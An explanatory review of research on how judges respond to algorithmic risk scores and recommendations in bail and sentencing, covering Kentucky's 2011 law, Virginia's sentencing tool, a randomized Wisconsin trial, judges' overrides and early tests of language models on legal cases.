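In June 2011, a new law attached a recommendation to these levels but did not change the scoring. It advised judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and gave no advice about the rest. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

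A score ranks people by risk, but someone still has to choose the level of risk at which a court should require money bail. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, at a time when judges released only 32% that way. Albright calculates that to preserve existing practice, the state would have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. Either threshold is compatible with the same predictions, so a judge could believe every score and still override the recommendation because she thinks a moderate risk is too high.

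Virginia judges receive a risk score on paper at sentencing. After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets, and the cover sheet shows the state guidelines' recommended sentencing range. A box below the range is labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means that a nonviolent offender scored below a cutoff and that the guidelines support probation or a shorter jail term in place of the usual sentence. Judges can find the exact score in the pages behind the cover sheet.

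### Kentucky's 2011 law

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. From June 2011, judges received a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, so the high-risk group shows what would probably have happened to the others without one. Release without money started at 31% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and rose by 15 percentage points more than among high-risk defendants. By the earlier formula for comparing groups, judges adopted the recommendation in about 22% of the cases in which they would otherwise have required money (15 ÷ 69).

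Part of this increase may have come from the score itself. Before the law, the officer and the judge could leave the risk level out of their phone call, and afterwards they had to discuss it. The law thus increased use of the score when it introduced the recommendation.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released, and that judges gradually moved back towards their old habits. A brief that she and the economist Jennifer Doleac wrote for the American Constitution Society (2018) likewise reports little or no effect on incarceration rates.

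These findings are compatible with Albright's, because bail terms can change without changing who is in jail. A defendant who could have paid $500 goes home whether or not the judge requires it. Short evaluations can also mislead. Because the response faded over time, a study that stopped a few months after the law took effect would have recorded it at its strongest.

*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) examines a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. The program cut their total hours in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Adherence was 100% by design. The comparison with the 2011 law is rough because the program covered only minor cases, but it suggests that much of a policy's effect can disappear when judges may decline to follow it.

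### Jumps at a threshold

In Kentucky, a defendant with 13 points differs very little from one with 14, but the judge hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second. If decisions change abruptly between the two scores, the likely cause is the label or the recommendation attached to it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It uses decisions about defendants just above the cutoff to estimate what judges would have decided about those just below it if they had received the higher label. Researchers therefore don't need to ask judges for an initial decision before showing them the prediction.

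Comparing people just above and below the threshold helps separate adherence from coincidental agreement, which a general link between scores and decisions cannot do. Judges would treat people with long criminal records more harshly even without a score, so harsher decisions at higher scores may be coincidental. Near the threshold, people have nearly the same records, and only the advice differs. But the jump in decisions at the threshold is an average over all judges, including any who ignored the advice, so it is closer to the product of usage and adherence than to adherence alone. It also applies only to people near the threshold.

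Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School made this comparison in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018). Albright summarises his finding as evidence that abrupt changes in risk labels affect criminal proceedings, and she also reports jumps in judges' decisions at score thresholds in Kentucky. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of release without money bail was for people who scored just below each threshold than for those just above it.

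| Threshold | Before the law | After the law | What the judge heard differently after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | The level only |
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | The level and the recommendation |

The 12.7-point jump would overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the level also changes at that threshold and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the jump from that period, which leaves 6.2 points.

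She uses the other threshold, between low and moderate risk, to estimate how often judges considered the risk level before the law. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation, so only the level can explain a change in the jump between them. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. It was therefore 80% as large before the law, which would make sense if judges had considered the level in about 80% of cases when it was optional. On that assumption, up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points came from judges hearing the level more often, and 4.6 to 6.2 points came from the recommendation itself.

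The 80% estimate is clever but fragile. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between the two jumps is not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that judges who began to hear the level responded to it like those who had always heard it. If every judge had always heard the level but had given it 20% less weight before the law, the jumps would look the same even though usage would have been 100%.

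Of defendants just above the high-risk line, 16% were released without money bail, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 30% to 40%, the figure Albright emphasises. The effect is much smaller as a measure of adherence. Without the recommendation, judges would have required money bail from roughly three quarters of the people just below the line, and the recommendation changed their decision in about 6% to 8% of those cases. Before-and-after comparisons at each score show increases of 10 to 20 points, so judges probably responded more to the recommendation for people further from the line.

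Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found a similar result at Virginia's cutoff in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that officials had adjusted scores to move people across the cutoff, such as sudden changes in age, race or criminal record there, and found none. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) gives the difference in sentences as 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

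Judges in Virginia granted the alternative punishment to 44% of the defendants recommended for it and to 16% of the others. Most of that 28-point gap probably reflects differences between the defendants rather than the recommendation's influence. Before the state introduced the tool, 79% of eligible defendants went to jail or prison. If the same share of defendants near the cutoff would have gone without the recommendation, a 6-point reduction means that judges changed their decision in about 8% of the cases that would otherwise have ended in jail or prison. This estimate leaves out defendants who still went to jail but for a shorter time.

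### Uneven use in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac found that only about 70% of the nonviolent offenders who seemed eligible for a score had one. Some who seemed eligible probably were not, because the records do not identify every exclusion. State officials told the researchers that court staff were less likely to complete the assessment when the prosecution and defence had already agreed on a sentence. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, so in some cases prosecutors rather than judges may be responding to the score.

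Judges may not read a completed worksheet. In a survey of Virginia judges by John Monahan and colleagues, half said that they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent assessment, and 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". These answers reflect what judges remember or wish to present about their use of the assessment. If the other half of judges ignored the score and heard half of the cases, the 6-point jump would be an average of zero in their cases and 12 points in the rest. The survey cannot confirm this, because a judge may say that she considers the score but never change a sentence because of it.

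Interviews suggest that usage can be even lower elsewhere. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research by Dasha Pruss, who interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool. They routinely ignored the tool, and some did not know they were supposed to use it. An analyst who saw only the sentencing records could mistake this lack of use for considered disagreement with the tool.

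Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump at the cutoff for each judge and classed those above the median as more responsive. They found no detectable change in racial disparities across the state. Among the more responsive judges, however, black defendants became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences rose by about 17%, both relative to white defendants. Each judge sees few defendants close to the cutoff, so chance must have put some judges in the wrong half. The result is a reason to look at individual courts, but it does not rank them reliably.

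Judges also consistently departed from the recommendation in favor of young defendants. The tool adds 13 points to a defendant's score for being under 30, more than the nine it adds for five or more previous terms in jail or prison. But judges gave defendants under 23 an alternative punishment 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 percentage points.

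Whether this is algorithm aversion depends on what the sentence is for. The tool predicts new felony convictions, and young people reoffend more. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame for what they do. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives.

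The tool did not reduce incarceration among nonviolent offenders, although Virginia had adopted it for that purpose. Judges became more lenient with people below the cutoff and harsher with people above it, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The state had not advised them to be harsher with anyone. Judges seem to have taken an empty box as a warning, much as operators take it as a sign of safety when an alarm does not sound. Another simulation in the appendix assumes that every defendant below the cutoff avoids jail, and finds that the incarceration rate among eligible defendants would fall by 19 percentage points.

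Reoffending did not clearly fall either. The tool predicts it poorly, so following the tool more closely might not have helped much. When one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the tool gives the first a higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more elaborate model that Stevenson and Doleac built from the same kind of records reached 59.1%. Judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, perhaps because they had learned how uninformative the scores were.

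### Protection from blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing her opinion of the defendant. In Albright's model, a judge weighs the blame she will face if someone she released commits a crime against the harm of keeping someone in jail. Suppose she counts the blame as a loss of 10 and detention as a loss of 2. If half of defendants cannot pay money bail, her average loss from requiring it is 1. Her average loss from releasing someone without money bail is 10 times the chance of a crime, so she requires it whenever that chance is above 10%.

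If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, halving her blame to 5, she requires money bail only when the defendant's chance of committing a crime is above 20%. She then releases a defendant with a 15% chance without requiring money, even though her estimate is still 15%.

To test this, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score gave no new information. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised this by about 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect beyond the prediction behind it, but weaker evidence that blame explains the effect. The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked.

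Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. Yet after it was introduced, the incarceration rate among people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think judges could point to a low score as a second opinion if someone they had treated leniently reoffended, and several judges suggested the same in interviews with them. Judges could not have learned from the score that sex offenders as a group were less dangerous than they had supposed, because it only ranked offenders.

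According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little. The judges may have been detaining more defendants of every kind to look tough, rather than giving the algorithm more weight. They would then agree more often with advice to detain and less often with advice to release.

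### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The studies of Kentucky and Virginia have to allow for whatever else changed when the tools arrived. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It adds up points for nine risk factors, with weights derived from about 750,000 past cases. More than 40 American counties use it.

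*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyses the preliminary data. Providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky. These opposite changes could cancel out in the average, so the small overall effect does not mean that the judge ignored the PSA.

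When a judge requires cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, researchers can't observe whether that person would have behaved well if released. This makes it hard to tell whether the PSA improved decisions. Comparing the number of crimes committed by released defendants is not enough, because a judge could lower that number by releasing hardly anyone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges each decision by what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail. These outcomes are mostly known for people who were released that way, but missing for the rest. Randomisation still makes a comparison possible, as an invented example shows.

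| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail and behaved well | 595 | 610 |
| Released without cash bail and did not | 105 | 100 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 290 |

Let *G* be the number of people in each group who would behave well if released without cash bail. *G* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. The judge imposed cash bail unnecessarily on *G* − 595 people without the score and *G* − 610 with it, which is 15 fewer whatever *G* is. With the score, the judge also released five fewer people who went on to offend or miss court, so the score prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. This method assumes that showing the judge the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

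In the real trial, the PSA did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA and a large language model, each used alone, would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. Those estimates are harder to make because an algorithm would have released some people without cash bail when the judge required it, and there is no record of how those people would have behaved.

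The trial measures the effect of access to the score, so it cannot distinguish a judge who does not read the report from one who reads it and keeps her own view. It may also understate the effect the PSA would have if a court used it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's responsiveness to a score depends partly on the design of the experiment, and cites evidence that people try to stay consistent with their own earlier decisions. A judge who sees the PSA in some cases might start to weigh criminal records the same way in the others, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

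### What judges add when they override

If judges follow an algorithm's advice only occasionally, the value of their independence depends on which cases they choose to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so, and that most chose no better than at random.

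Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 people, of whom 120 (15%) would commit a crime or miss court. A judge overrides it and detains 100 of the 800. If she chose them at random, about 15 of the 100 would have committed a crime or missed court. If she had useful information that the algorithm lacked, that number might be 40. If it is only 15, her overrides prevented no more crimes and missed court dates than random selection would have, and they kept 85 people in jail who would have committed no crime and attended court.

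Her override rate would be 12.5% in each case, so a court that took overrides as proof of independent thought would give her the same credit in all of them. Under the rational benchmark described earlier, a judge who disagrees with the algorithm in the wrong cases has a discrimination loss. She would also accept wrong recommendations, because she can't tell which ones are wrong.

Here too, no one can observe how detained people would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues developed their own methods for estimating this without a randomized trial. For instance, where similar cases go to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, researchers can use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

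Virginia's judges could defend their overrides as mercy towards the young, but that defence is weaker here. Under bail law, these judges may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct before trial, so mercy is not a legitimate reason to override. Most of the overrides look like algorithm aversion.

In Dane County, however, the judge was more accurate than the PSA. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different judges, algorithms and measures of success. Imai and colleagues suggest that the PSA's recommendations are harsher than necessary unless a community places great weight on preventing crimes and missed court dates. A judge can easily outperform an algorithm that recommends cash bail too often. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime, but such large gains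 in simulations also depend on the algorithm and on everyone obeying it.

### Judges and language models

Judges receive a risk score with the case file, but they usually have to ask for a language model's opinion. The studies above therefore provide little evidence of how often judges would consult a language model or how closely they would follow it.

*Judge AI* (2026) tests a popular language model on its own, using nearly the same materials that human judges had worked from in earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Using experimental cases instead of published ones reduced the risk that the outcomes were already in the model's training data. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of a group of students.

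No judge in this experiment saw the model's answers, so it does not measure how often judges use a model or how closely they follow it. It does make any future figures harder to interpret. If judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law on purpose, they will often disagree with a model that applies it strictly, so a low agreement rate would not mean they were careless or prejudiced against AI. In the Wisconsin data, a judge who deferred to the language model about cash bail would have made more mistakes.

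Surveys that ask judges whether they use language models need careful reading for the same reason as the Virginia survey. A judge who uses a chatbot to tidy up a speech and one who asks it whether to grant bail might both answer yes. Even a precise question about cases would measure only usage. To measure adherence, researchers could plant errors in a language model's memos on invented cases, as suggested for police scores.

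### Does "automation bias" fit?

Judges in these studies follow recommendations some of the time, and in both Kentucky and Virginia their response seems to have weakened over time. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Such modest effects would be unlikely if judges deferred automatically.

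Judges' response to the predictions, where it exists, could still partly be automation bias in the psychologists' sense. One possible example is treating a defendant with 13 points more leniently than one with 14. In Kentucky, though, the judge heard only "moderate" or "high" and could not know that the two defendants were a point apart. In Virginia, the exact score was a few pages further on, so a judge who gave a very different sentence because of a ticked box had not read available evidence. The term "automation bias" therefore fits Virginia better, although the effect there was small, at 6 percentage points.

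The term "automation bias" fits judges' response to Kentucky's recommendation less well. A judge who releases someone because the legislature has advised it, or because she will now escape blame, may have examined all the evidence and understood it correctly. Training her to be more sceptical of algorithms would not address either reason. She would still count as biased under the looser definition in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, which treats a judge's responsiveness to a score as her automation bias.

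The most direct test would use recommendations known to be wrong, and the closest example in court records involves no algorithm. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline calculations. Some defendants received a recommended sentence that was too high or too low because someone had added up the worksheet incorrectly by hand, and the errors changed their actual sentences. Judges can evidently follow a wrong number that they could have checked, but their failure to catch these mistakes may have less to do with automation than with the authority of an official form.
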